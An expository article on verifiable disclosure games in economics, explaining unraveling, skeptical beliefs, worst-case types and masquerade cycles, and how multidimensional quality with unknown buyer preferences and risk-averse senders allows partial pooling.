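# Partial unraveling of disclosure when quality has many dimensions

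## Why silence fails when quality has one dimension

A disclosure game is a model from economics and game theory in which a sender has information that matters to a receiver and can prove it. The receiver acts on what the sender shows. The standard example is a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who must decide what to pay for it. Another is a driver with an accident record and an insurer. The sender cannot lie but can stay silent, and economists use the model to study how much the sender reveals when no law requires disclosure.

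In the classic argument, all information about quality is disclosed. The best seller discloses so that buyers don't mistake it for an average one. The next best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this reasoning unraveling, a word that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace to Viscusi's 1978 work on labor markets. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the argument its standard form. Grossman also concluded that where proof costs nothing, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing useful to a law that forbids them to lie.

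### The game

First, chance picks the sender's type, which here is a level of quality. The sender sees the type and chooses a message. Finally, the receiver reads the message, forms a belief about the type, and acts. The receiver does not see the type but knows from the start how likely each one is. In the simplest case, the receiver pays a price equal to the quality he expects, and the sender wants that price to be as high as possible.

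A verifiable message must be true but may be vague. In Grossman's example, the seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or may say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two ounces. A message is a set of types, and a sender may send only sets that contain the true type. If quality runs from 1 to 5, a sender of quality 4 can prove it by sending {4}, can be vague by sending "at least 2", which is {2, 3, 4, 5}, or can send {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which amounts to silence. The sender cannot send {5}, because it does not contain 4. Grossman excluded lies for two reasons. He wanted to know what a disclosure law would add to a law against fraud. He also reasoned that where anyone can check a claim for free after the sale, sellers will back their claims with warranties, and buyers will treat a claim without a warranty as if the seller had said nothing.

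How the receiver interprets silence depends on which types of sender stay silent, which in turn depends on how they expect him to interpret it. In an equilibrium, the players' strategies and beliefs are consistent with each other. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) sets out four conditions for the usual concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. First, each type of sender chooses the message that is best for it, given how the receiver will respond. Second, the receiver chooses the best action given his beliefs. Third, after any message, he considers possible only the types that could truthfully have sent it. Fourth, after any message that some type actually sends, his beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. After a message that no type sends, Bayes' rule does not apply, and he may hold any belief that the evidence permits.

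Milgrom points out that Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, allows the salesman to stay silent. If the buyer resolves to ignore every report, a salesman who knows this might as well report nothing, and each is then doing the best he can against the other. But a buyer who is shown proof of high quality has no reason to ignore it. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and the closely related concept that Milgrom uses both exclude this case, because they require the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible message, including those that are never sent.

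### Qualities 1 to 5

Suppose that the five qualities are equally likely and proof is free. If every type stays silent, the types are pooling, which means that they send the same message and the receiver cannot tell them apart. He pays the average, 3. Senders of quality 4 and 5 could prove their quality and collect 4 and 5, so neither will stay in the pool. A sender of quality 3 gets 3 either way. The receiver can work this out, so he infers that a silent sender has quality 1, 2 or 3 and pays only 2. A sender of quality 3 then has a reason to leave the pool too.

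| Types still silent | Price of silence | Types that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The rows are steps of reasoning that both sides can go through before anyone speaks. At the bottom, a party with quality 1 is indifferent between proving its quality and saying nothing, since it gets 1 either way.

Vague claims do no better than silence. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. Disclosure in this literature can therefore be full even when some senders don't state an exact figure. Milgrom calls it full when the sender's strategy conceals nothing that bears on the receiver's decision,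 so the seller of quality 1 who says nothing has disclosed fully.

### Existence and uniqueness

The statement that the sender reveals everything combines the claim that full disclosure is an equilibrium with the claim that no other equilibrium exists. These claims have different proofs, and the difference matters a lot when the setting changes.

To show that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists, it is enough to find beliefs that make concealment unprofitable. Grossman has the receiver read every vague message as coming from the lowest quality it allows. Silence then fetches 1, "at least 3" fetches 3, and "either 2 or 5" fetches 2. No sender can beat the price that exact proof would bring, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. These are called skeptical beliefs, after Milgrom's description of the receiver's attitude as "extreme skepticism". In the example, silence cannot fetch more than 1,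 because quality 1 would then stay silent while the others disclosed, and a receiver who knew that would go back to paying 1. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) extends the idea beyond a single scale by having the skeptical receiver attribute each message to a worst-case type, meaning one that no other possible sender of that message would want to pass for. On a single scale, this is the lowest quality the message allows.

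The equilibrium outcome is unique because no pool containing different qualities can last. The receiver pays the pool's average quality, so the best type in it gains by proving its quality and leaving. Milgrom's proof covers all pools at once. In equilibrium, each type must receive at least its own quality, since it could always have proved it. In the example, the five payments must therefore add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. But a receiver whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule does not overpay on average, so his payments average 3 and add up to exactly 15. Each type therefore receives exactly its own quality.

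The existence argument also depends more on beliefs than the uniqueness argument does, because it relies on how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends. The uniqueness argument uses only one such message, the one that proves the sender's type exactly, which leaves the receiver nothing to interpret. Ali and colleagues call the uniqueness argument the more powerful one, but it also fails more easily.

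The leading example from Ali and colleagues reverses the usual roles. The sender is a buyer who can prove how much a good is worth to her, and the receiver is a monopolist who then sets a price. The good is worth 2 or 3 to her with equal probability. If neither type discloses, the monopolist earns 2 by charging 2 and an average of 1.5 by charging 3, so he charges 2, and a buyer who values the good at 3 gets a surplus of 1. Proving her value would leave her no surplus, because the monopolist would charge exactly that value. Neither type gains by disclosing, so silence is an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if the monopolist assumes that a silent buyer values the good at 3 and charges 3, because silence then leaves her no surplus either. In the general version of their model, Ali and colleagues find equilibria ranging from full disclosure to none.

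The opposite failure is also possible, though more of a curiosity. Milgrom notes that if some message has no worst interpretation, because quality has no lower bound, his game has no equilibrium. His theorem that every equilibrium reveals everything is then vacuously true.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) repeats the result that skepticism toward silence forces full revelation in the models of Grossman and Milgrom. It adds that other models typically have many equilibria, which differ in how the receiver interprets messages that nobody sends.

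### What the argument takes for granted

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling and say they are often strong. The example depends mainly on four of them.

The unraveling argument requires that proof be free. Suppose instead that proof costs 0.8 and silence costs nothing. If only senders of quality 1 stay silent, silence earns 1. A sender of quality 2 nets 1.2 by disclosing, so the receiver still learns the quality in every case. But if senders of quality 2 are also expected to stay silent, silence earns 1.5 and they prefer it to disclosing. A sender of quality 3 nets 2.2 by disclosing and still does so. A small cost therefore keeps full disclosure as an equilibrium but adds a second one, in which qualities 1 and 2 pool. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model where the cost varies at random. Full unraveling is an equilibrium there exactly when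 the value disclosed always covers the cost, but equilibria with partial disclosure may also exist. If the cost in the example rises above 1, full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium, because a sender of quality 2 does better by staying silent even if the receiver then assumes quality 1.

Unraveling also requires the receiver to be sure that the sender has evidence. Suppose that half of all senders, whatever their quality, have none. The receiver then cannot tell whether a silent sender is hiding bad news or has no evidence to disclose. In the example, informed senders of quality 1 and 2 stay silent, those of quality 3, 4 and 5 disclose, and the receiver estimates a silent sender's quality at about 2.57. Ali and colleagues credit a 1985 paper by Dye with identifying this obstacle.

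Next, the sender's payoff has to rise with perceived quality. This condition fails for the buyer who faces a monopolist, since she gains nothing by proving a high value. It can fail for sellers too. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, construct a market with two rival firms in which a firm may conceal high quality even when disclosure is free, because revealing it would make the two products closer substitutes and drive prices down. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, give sufficient conditions for complete revelation in a wider class of games, along with examples where it fails. The receiver also has to know what the sender wants him to believe, or he cannot tell what to be skeptical about. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a strategically sophisticated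 receiver who knows the relevant variables and the sender's preferences may get all the information from one interested party, without competition among several. Real receivers are often less alert, and laboratory subjects in particular tend to overestimate the quality of senders who disclose nothing.

The remaining assumption is that all receivers rank the types in the same order. Both of the 1981 papers allow for products with many attributes. Quality in Grossman's model is a vector of characteristics, but his buyers are identical, so he can rank the vectors by what a buyer would pay for each, and his argument uses only that ranking. Milgrom's salesman can have any amount of data about his product, but the data matter to the buyer only through the expected quality they imply. For this argument, then, quality has one dimension whenever all receivers agree on the ranking, however many attributes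 the product has. Grossman saw that "many types of consumers" would be a problem. He wrote that a monopolist who tells less than everything might use the uncertainty to sort buyers by their willingness to pay, though he thought that better devices for this probably existed.

### Two products that nobody can rank

Suppose two products are scored on durability and speed, one at (4,0) and the other at (0,4). A receiver who puts weight *w* on durability and 1 − *w* on speed values a product at the weighted sum of its scores. At *w* = 3/4, the durable product is worth 3 and the fast one 1. If the sender knows the receiver's weights, the argument above applies, so the seller of (4,0) discloses and the receiver infers (0,4) from silence. At *w* = 1/4, the values are reversed, and the receiver infers (4,0) from silence.

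Now suppose the sender is equally likely to face either kind of receiver and doesn't know which. If both types are equally common and stay silent, the receiver expects the average product, (2,2), which is worth 2 to him whichever weights he has. A type that proves its quality gets 3 from one kind of receiver and 1 from the other, which also averages 2, so neither type gains by disclosing. In the earlier example the best types left the silent pool first, but here neither type is best. There is also no obvious type to suspect, because a receiver who cares about durability fears one product and a receiver who cares about speed fears the other. This leaves open whether the receiver can still interpret silence harshly enough to make full disclosure an equilibrium and, if so, whether anything rules out the equilibria in which the sender says nothing.

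## When types with several attributes have a worst case

With the durable product and the fast one, full disclosure is an equilibrium only if buyers can interpret silence in a way that deters both sellers from staying silent. Seidmann and Winter (1997) introduced worst-case types in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* to deal with a similar problem, where senders' ideal actions vary with their type. Hagenbach and colleagues used that idea to build a general test that applies to any collection of types, whether they are numbers on a scale or lists of attributes.

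### Who wants to pass for whom

Let *v*(*s*|*t*) be the payoff to a sender of type *t* when the receiver is sure that the type is *s* and acts on that belief. Hagenbach and colleagues call this the masquerading payoff. Honest disclosure earns *v*(*t*|*t*), so type *t* wants to pass for type *s* when *v*(*s*|*t*) is greater than *v*(*t*|*t*). The masquerade relation can be drawn as a graph with a point for each type and an arrow from *t* to *s* whenever *t* wants to pass for *s*. For sellers of quality 1 to 5, every arrow points to a higher quality. Quality 2 has arrows to 3, 4 and 5, and no arrows leave quality 5.

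In the drawing, a type is a worst case for a set if no arrow from within the set points to it. The drawing does not depend on how common each type is or on the size of the gain.

Two types can each want to pass for the other, in which case the set of both has no worst-case type. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) gives the example of a phone company that has just decided whether to enter the tablet market, where a rival already sells. If the company is going to enter, it wants the rival to think it is staying out, so that the rival does not start defensive research on a new tablet. If it is staying out, it wants the rival to expect it to enter and to spend money on tablets instead of phones. Generals who have committed their troops to one front are in a similar position.

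### Two conditions for full disclosure

Theorem 1 of Hagenbach and colleagues concerns full-disclosure equilibria in which the receiver attributes any unexpected message to a single type. Such an equilibrium exists if and only if the game meets two conditions:

- Every message has a worst-case type among the types that could send it.
- The sender has an evidence base, which is a different message for each type, chosen so that no other type able to send it wants to pass for that type.

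These are enough because no sender gains by deviating when each type sends its own message from the evidence base and the receiver attributes every other message to that message's worst-case type. If a sender borrows another type's message, the receiver takes the sender for that type, but by construction nobody who can borrow the message wants this. If a sender tries a message that no type was supposed to send, the receiver attributes it to its worst-case type, which nobody able to send the message wants to pass for.

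The conditions are also necessary. If some message has no worst-case type, then whichever single type the receiver attributes it to, another type that can send the message would like to be mistaken for that type, and will send it. If there is no evidence base, then however the types divide up the messages, some type can send a message that makes the receiver mistake it for a type it would rather be.

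Exact proofs of type always form an evidence base, because no other type can send them, but weaker proofs are often enough. A seller of quality 3 only needs to prove "at least 3", since the only other sellers who can prove this have higher quality and don't want to pass for quality 3. Proving "at most 3" would not help, because sellers of quality 1 and 2 could also prove it and would want to pass for quality 3.

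With several attributes, the evidence base can fail because one of them cannot be proved. Suppose products score 0 or 4 on durability and on speed, and a laboratory can certify durability but nobody can certify speed. The seller of (4,0) can then send every message that the seller of (4,4) can, so full disclosure is impossible whatever the receiver believes about silence. If every type can prove itself exactly, the only remaining question is whether each vague message has a worst-case type.

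### Cycles

A masquerade cycle is a sequence of types in which each type wants to pass for the next and the last wants to pass for the first. Hagenbach and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that every finite set of types has a worst-case type exactly when there are no such cycles.

The types on a cycle form a set with no worst-case type, since an arrow reaches every member. Conversely, if a finite set has no worst-case type, then for every member, some other member wants to pass for it. We can therefore start at any member, move to one that wants to pass for it, and repeat. Because the set is finite, we eventually return to a type we have already visited, and the types from its first visit onward form a cycle.

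Another equivalent form of the proposition is easier to use. The relation has no cycles exactly when one can give each type a score so that every arrow leads from a lower score to a higher one. The type with the lowest score in a set is then a worst case for that set. With infinitely many types, a set may have no lowest score, so Hagenbach and colleagues assume that the provable sets are closed and bounded and that payoffs satisfy a mild continuity condition.

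Without cycles, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the sender has an evidence base. With a cycle, whether it is an equilibrium depends on which vague messages the sender can send. In one of the games that Hagenbach and Perez-Richet designed, the sender holds two cards, each yellow or blue, and may show both, one or neither. A sender with two yellow cards wants to pass for one with two blue cards and vice versa, while a sender with one of each is content. The receiver can attribute silence to the mixed hand, which no other sender wants to pass for, so full disclosure is an equilibrium despite the cycle. It would stop being one if the sender could also prove "my cards match", because only the two types who want to pass for each other could send that message. Extra means of proof can therefore destroy full disclosure by giving the sender a new way to be vague.

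### Many attributes, one payoff

Types with several attributes can have a worst case even if quality has no natural ordering, because the ordering that matters is over the sender's payoffs, which are single numbers. Suppose the sender's payoff is type-independent, meaning that it depends only on what the receiver believes or does. For example, if sellers care only about the price, a dollar is worth the same to the maker of a durable product as to the maker of a fast one. The masquerading payoff *v*(*s*|*t*) is then the same for every true type *t*, and can itself serve as the score. Every arrow leads to a type with a higher payoff, so no chain of arrows can return to where it began. This is Remark 2 of Hagenbach and colleagues. Together with exact proof, it makes full disclosure an equilibrium however many attributes there are.

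This still holds when the sender doesn't know the receiver's weights, because the sender can average over them. As before, the receiver is equally likely to put a weight of 3/4 or 1/4 on durability. There are now two more products in addition to the original pair.

| Product (durability, speed) | Worth to a durability buyer | Worth to a speed buyer | Average payoff from proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
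| (4,0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,4) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (2,1) | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The worst-case type is (2,1). If both kinds of buyer assume that a silent seller has this product, silence earns a seller 1.5 on average, so no seller gains by it. But the durability buyer likes (0,4) least, and the speed buyer likes (4,0) least. To deter silence, buyers have to assume the seller has the product that earns the least on average, which may not be the one they like least.

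With only the original two products, the averages are equal, so either product can be the worst case. A seller then gets the same average by staying silent as by proving what its product is. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium here too, although both sellers are indifferent between disclosing and staying silent.

Both kinds of buyer suspect the same product in these calculations because Hagenbach and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, which is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They prove that observers who attribute an unexpected message to a single type must all attribute it to the same type, whatever each of them privately knows. In an online appendix, they drop this requirement and let the suspected type depend on private knowledge. A durability buyer may then suspect (0,4) while a speed buyer suspects (4,0). Each pays only 1 for a silent seller's product, so both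 of the original sellers strictly prefer proof. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium under either concept, but the looser one lets buyers judge silence much more harshly.

The shared reading requires the receiver to know how the sender expects the weights to be distributed, because the worst case can change with that distribution. If nine buyers in ten care mainly about durability, (0,4) is worth 1.2 on average and (2,1) is worth 1.7, so the receiver should suspect (0,4). All sellers must also expect the same mix of buyers. If makers of durable products expect three-quarters of their buyers to favor speed, and makers of fast products expect three-quarters to favor durability, each would earn an average of 1.5 by proving its own product and 2.5 by passing for the other, so they would want to swap. Although both care only about the price, their payoffs are then no longer type-independent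 in the sense that Remark 2 requires.

If no receiver would rather have less of any attribute, and all combinations of scores occur, the type with the lowest score on every attribute is the worst for every receiver. With two attributes scored from 0 to 4, that type is (0,0). A buyer can therefore attribute silence to it without knowing what other buyers want or what the seller expects. The same reasoning applies to partial reports. If a seller proves a durability of 4 and omits speed, the buyer assumes a speed of 0 and treats the product as (4,0).

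Trade-offs between attributes can remove this common worst case. If engineers can only make a product faster by making it less durable, nothing on the market scores (0,0), and a buyer who assumed that score would be assuming a product that doesn't exist. There is also no common worst case when receivers want opposite things. Some people want a sweet wine and others a dry one, so neither end of the scale is worst for everyone. In both cases, the seller's average payoff still ranks the types, and full disclosure remains an equilibrium under the conditions of Remark 2. But even when there is a worst-case type, other equilibria can exist. Ali and colleagues assume that every message has a worst-case type and still find equilibria in which some types pool.

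### Three corners of a triangle

When exact proof is free, full disclosure can fail only if what the sender wants the receiver to believe varies with the truth. In one example, three equally likely types, A, B and C, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and each type's two attributes are its coordinates. The receiver wants to choose a point in the plane as close as possible to the true type, so he picks the probability-weighted mean of the types he thinks possible. The sender's payoff is minus the squared distance from the receiver's choice to a target. Type A's target is B, type B's is C, and type C's is A.

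If a sender proves its type, the receiver chooses that type's corner, which is a full side away from the sender's target, and the sender gets -1. If all three types stay silent, the receiver chooses the center of the triangle. The center is 1/√3 from each corner, so every type gets -1/3. All three types therefore prefer that everyone stay silent rather than that everyone disclose.

That alone would not prevent full disclosure from being an equilibrium, since a harsh reading of silence might still deter every type from staying silent. In this case no reading can. Whatever the receiver believes about a silent sender, the mean of his belief lies in the triangle. To deter type A, that point must be at least 1 away from B, and the only such points in the triangle are the corners A and C. To deter type B, it must be at least 1 away from C, which leaves A and B. To deter type C, it must be at least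 1 away from A, which leaves B and C. No point meets all three requirements. If the receiver attributes silence to A, for example, type C stays silent and hits its target exactly.

The failure here goes beyond Theorem 1, which covers only beliefs that attribute silence to a single type. Beliefs that spread probability across types also fail. Partial disclosure does not help either, because if any two types pool and the third proves itself, the receiver still has no response to silence that deters every type. The only equilibrium in which no type randomizes is the one in which all three stay silent.

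The example depends on having a second dimension. The corners form a cycle in which each wants to pass for the next, but no two want to pass for each other. A wants to pass for B, for instance, but B gains nothing by passing for A. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that a cycle on a line must include two types that want to swap if payoffs are single-peaked, meaning that a sender who would gain by passing for some distant type would also gain by passing for any type in between. In a cycle of more than two types on a line, some type must want to pass for another that lies beyond a third type on the cycle. It would also gain by passing for that third type, which gives a shorter cycle, and repeating the step leaves two types that want to swap. In the plane, a cycle can go around without any type lying between another type and the one it wants to pass for, so this argument doesn't apply.

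### Bias in several dimensions

A sender's payoff can depend on her type without creating a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues consider a sender who likes the receiver to know the truth but also gains from appearing close to one of several social stereotypes, or to the positions of lobbies that reward experts for convenient findings. Her payoff is minus the distance between her apparent and true types, minus a multiple, which may vary by type, of the distance between her apparent type and the nearest stereotype. Since any pretense lowers the first term, a sender will pretend only to look closer to a stereotype. Every arrow therefore leads to a type closer to a stereotype, and the receiver can attribute a vague message to the type farthest from any stereotype among those that could have sent it. Proposition 4 extends this to any payoff with one part that is highest at the truth and another that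 rewards all types for the same appearances, though perhaps by different amounts.

More often, economists describe an expert as biased. In several dimensions the bias is a vector *b*(*t*), which points from the true type *t* to the type that the sender would most like to pass for. In its simplest form, the masquerading payoff is minus the squared distance between the apparent type *s* and that ideal:

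*v*(*s*|*t*) = −‖*s* − *t* − *b*(*t*)‖²

Proposition 5 of Hagenbach and colleagues shows that such biases produce no cycles if two conditions hold. First, the bias must be the gradient of a potential function φ, so that at each point it points in the direction in which φ rises fastest and its length equals the slope in that direction. Second, φ must not be too concave, meaning that φ + ½‖*t*‖² must be convex.

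The proof adds up gains around a loop. Expanding the squares shows that a sender of type *t* who passes for *s* gains

2*b*(*t*)·(*s* − *t*) − ‖*s* − *t*‖²

compared with telling the truth. Take any list of types in which each passes for the next and the last passes for the first. A known property of the gradients of convex functions implies that, under the conditions of the proposition, these gains add up to zero or less. On a masquerade cycle every gain would be positive, so there can be no such cycle. In the triangle, each type gains 1 by passing for the next, and the total is 3. If one measures positions from the center, each type's ideal is its own position turned through 120 degrees. A bias that swirls like this is not the gradient of anything.

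The limit on concavity matters when senders want to look more ordinary than they are. Suppose attributes are measured from a central type at the origin and *b*(*t*) = −*kt*, so that each sender wants to appear closer to the center, and more strongly so as *k* rises. The conditions hold as long as *k* is at most 1. At *k* = 1, every type would most like to pass for the central one, and the receiver can deter vagueness by assuming the sender is the most extreme type that fits the evidence. When *k* is above 1, senders want to appear to be on the opposite side of the center. At *k* = 1.5, the type at (1,0) would ideally appear to be at (−0.5,0), which is closer to (−1,0) than to the truth. The reverse is true of the type at (−1,0), so each would rather be mistaken for the other than be identified correctly.

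Biases that point away from the center do not cause this problem. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, gives an example on a single scale, in which a patient asks a doctor for a diagnosis before agreeing to surgery. Both want more surgery for worse conditions, but a fairly healthy patient wants more than the doctor does, and a sicker one wants less. The doctor is therefore tempted to make mild cases look milder and severe ones more severe, and the patient can read a vague diagnosis as a case in the middle. Hagenbach and colleagues also combine the two patterns, with a sender who exaggerates one attribute and plays down another. No cycle arises if the pull toward the center on the second attribute has a strength of at most 1.

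### Full disclosure without a worst-case type

Mathis uses the term "worst case inference" for a reading of a message that deters every type that could send it, even if the reading matches none of those types. Suppose that the types are 0, 1, 3 and 4 and that a sender can only prove its type or stay silent. Types 0 and 1 each want to pass for the other, as do types 3 and 4, and a sender's payoff is minus the squared distance between the receiver's action and the type it wants to pass for. A type that proves itself earns -1. Each of the four is a type that another wants to pass for, so silence has no worst-case type. But a receiver who thinks all four equally likely will respond to silence with their mean, 2, which is 1 or 2 away from each sender's target. Silence then earns -1 or -4, so no type gains by it. The triangle has no such point, because every point between the corners is closer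 to the targets than the corners are.

Hagenbach and colleagues make the same point with a sender whose bias is hidden. A receiver can adopt policy A or policy B, or keep the status quo. The sender has evidence favoring A or B and privately prefers A or B, not necessarily the same one, so there are four equally likely types. The sender can prove what the evidence favors but cannot prove its preference. The right policy is worth 1 to the receiver and the wrong one -1, while the sender gets 1 from the policy it prefers and -1 from the other.

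Two of the four types have evidence against their own preference. One prefers A but has evidence for B, and the other prefers B but has evidence for A. Each wants to be mistaken for the other, so the receiver has no worst-case type to assume when the sender is silent. Whether the receiver responds to silence by adopting A, adopting B or tossing a coin between them, at least one of these two types does better by hiding its evidence than by showing it.

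The option of keeping the status quo can make full disclosure an equilibrium. A receiver who thinks the evidence behind a silence is as likely to favor A as B expects 0 from either policy, so he is willing to keep the status quo if it is worth at least 0 to him. If it is also worth less than -1 to the sender, every sender would rather see the less favored policy adopted than nothing done. Senders then disclose because silence would lead to the status quo. For example, a committee that can leave a post vacant can get an adviser who dreads a vacancy to disclose, provided the committee does not mind a vacancy too much.

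Full disclosure fails if the status quo is not bad enough for the sender or is too bad for the receiver. The receiver can then at best identify the two types whose evidence agrees with their preference, while the other two stay silent. Ali and colleagues give an example with only two actions and therefore no neutral option. Types below one half want the action that suits types above one half, and vice versa. Whatever the receiver does after silence, one of the two groups gains, and no equilibrium comes close to the payoffs of full disclosure. In *Manipulative Disclosure*, Mezzetti (2020) studies an expert whose bias could go in either direction and finds that some types get the decision maker to choose exactly what they want, while most of the others move her choice partway toward theirs.

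## Why silence can pay when the receiver's weights are unknown

Even when a worst-case type makes full disclosure an equilibrium, there may be a second equilibrium in which some types stay silent and do better. If quality were measured on a single scale, the best type in any silent pool would gain by disclosing. But when quality has several attributes and the sender doesn't know the receiver's weights, the sender may prefer being judged as the pool's average to being identified as any of its members, so no type in the pool wants to disclose.

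### The payoff from an average

The receiver knows his weights *w* and, as before, values a product with scores *x* at the weighted sum *w*·*x*. The sender knows only how likely each set of weights is, and these probabilities are the same for every type of sender. If a message leaves the receiver unsure of the type, he works out *q*, the list of mean scores on each attribute among the types that might have sent it. Because his valuation is a weighted sum, he needs only these means to work out the product's expected value to him, *w*·*q*.

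Let *u*(*a*) be the sender's payoff when the receiver expects the product to be worth *a*. In the simplest case *a* is also the price he pays. The sender has to average over the weights it might face:

*U*(*q*) = E[*u*(*w*·*q*)]

A sender who proves its type *t* gets *U*(*t*), and a sender in a pool gets *U*(*q*), where *q* is the pool's mean. The true type affects the payoff only if the sender proves it, so the payoff is type-independent. As before, this makes full disclosure an equilibrium whenever each type can prove itself exactly.

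This also means that any other division of the types into pools is an equilibrium if and only if every type earns at least what it would get by proving itself. A type that earned less would prove itself instead. If no type earns less, each pool's members can send a message that lists exactly them, which no outsider can truthfully send, and skeptical beliefs deter any unexpected message. Koessler and Renault reach the same condition in *When does a firm disclose product information?* for a firm that also chooses its price. If a pool's message is silence, which anyone can send, the equilibrium also requires that no type outside the pool prefer silence to what it already gets.

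### When the sender cares only about the average price

If *u* is linear, say *u*(*a*) = *a*, the formula reduces to *U*(*q*) = E[*w*]·*q*. Each type then has a single expected score, and a pool's payoff is the average of its members' expected scores, so the game is equivalent to the one-dimensional one.

In the earlier table, the products (3,3), (4,0), (0,4) and (2,1) had expected scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1.5. If the products are equally common and every seller is silent, each seller earns 2.125, so the seller of (3,3) does better by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers then earn about 1.83, so the sellers of (4,0) and (0,4) disclose too, and only the seller of (2,1) stays silent.

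Milgrom's adding-up argument also applies here, so in every equilibrium each type gets its own expected score. Only types with equal expected scores can pool. The sellers of (4,0) and (0,4) could both say "one of my scores is 4 and the other is 0" and earn 2, the same as they would earn by proving their exact scores. A durability buyer would like to know which score is which, but neither seller gains or loses by telling him.

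So when a sender does not know the weights, tied types can stay silent but gain nothing by it. In *Silence is Safest*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng write that uncertainty about the receiver's preferences is not enough to stop unraveling, because one can still rank the expected payoffs from disclosure.

### When the sender dislikes risk

With a concave payoff, each increase in price is worth less to the sender than the last. If *u* is the square root, a price of 1 is worth 1 and a price of 4 is worth only 2. The sender then prefers a sure price of 2 to an even chance of 4 or nothing, because the sure price is worth about 1.41 and the gamble is worth 1 on average.

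Consider a pool in which type *tᵢ* has probability *pᵢ*. A receiver with weights *w* expects the product to be worth *w*·*q*, which is the average of the members' values *w*·*tᵢ*. For a concave *u*, the payoff from an average is at least the average of the payoffs, a result known as Jensen's inequality. This holds for every *w*, so it still holds after averaging over the weights:

*U*(*q*) ≥ Σ *pᵢ* *U*(*tᵢ*)

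If *u* is strictly concave, the two sides are equal only when almost every receiver values all members of the pool equally. Otherwise pooling creates a surplus, and Milgrom's adding-up argument no longer applies.

On a single scale, the best member leaves the pool despite the surplus, however much it dislikes risk. The same is true with many attributes if the sender knows *w*, because *w*·*q* then puts the pool's members on a single scale. But when *w* is unknown, the members are points in a multidimensional space, and their mean can have a higher *U* than any of them.

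### Four types, worked through

Suppose the weights are (1,0) or (0,1) with equal chance, so each receiver cares about only one attribute. The sender's payoff is the square root of the price, and the sender's type is equally likely to be A = (4,0), B = (0,4), C = (1,1) or D = (2,2).

If A proves its type, one kind of receiver pays 4 and the other pays 0, so A's average payoff is ½·2 + ½·0 = 1. B's average payoff is also 1. C gets a price of 1 from everyone, for a payoff of 1, and D gets a price of 2, for a payoff of 1.41.

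| Type | Payoff from proof | Payoff if all four are silent | Payoff if only D discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4,0) | 1 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| B = (0,4) | 1 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| C = (1,1) | 1 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| D = (2,2) | 1.41 | 1.32 | 1.41 |

If all four types stay silent, the receiver expects (1.75, 1.75) and pays 1.75, which is worth 1.32 to the sender. D can get more than that by disclosing, so it does. The mean of the other three is (5/3, 5/3), so silence is now worth √(5/3), or 1.29. None of those three would get more than 1.29 by disclosing, so unraveling stops there. A, B and C stay silent, D discloses, and no type gains by switching.

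Full disclosure is an equilibrium here too. If the receiver attributes silence to C, a silent type earns 1, which is no more than any type earns by proving its type. Of the fifteen ways to divide the four types into groups, six are equilibria by the test above. One is full disclosure, and in another A, B and C pool. In three others, two of A, B and C pool while the other two types prove their types. In the last, A, B and D each disclose only that their scores add up to 4. Each then earns 1.41, which is a gain for A and B and makes no difference to D.

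Now suppose the sender learns the weights before choosing a message, and the receiver knows this. If the receiver cares only about the first attribute, the four types are worth 4, 0, 1 and 2 to him. A discloses because proof brings it 4 and silence only 5/3. The average first score of B and C is 0.5, so C discloses too, and the receiver infers that a silent sender is B. If he cares only about the second attribute, A and B change places. Either way he learns everything that matters to his decision. A is now valued at 4 half the time and at 0 the other half, so its average payoff falls from 1.29 to 1. In this example the sender is better off not knowing what the receiver wants, as long as the receiver knows the sender doesn't know.

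### A worthless type in the pool

Replacing C and D with Z = (0,0), the worst type for every receiver, tests whether the pool depends on C and whether a truly bad type would break it up by lowering the average. Z has probability *z*, and A and B share the rest equally. If all three are silent, the mean on each attribute is 4·(1 − *z*)/2 = 2(1 − *z*), and silence is worth √(2(1 − *z*)) to each of them.

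A and B each get 1 from proof and 2(1 − *z*) from silence, where *z* is the share of senders who are worthless, so they stay silent as long as *z* is at most one half. If *z* is one third, silence gives them about 1.33. At one half it gives them exactly 1, and above one half A and B disclose and Z gets nothing.

With a linear payoff, A and B would each get 2 from proof and 2(1 − *z*) from silence, so even a few worthless senders would make them choose proof. With the square-root payoff, they will give up as much as half of the average price for a price that does not depend on who the receiver is. A more cautious sender would give up more. If the payoff is the fourth root of the price, A and B stay silent until seven in eight senders are worthless.

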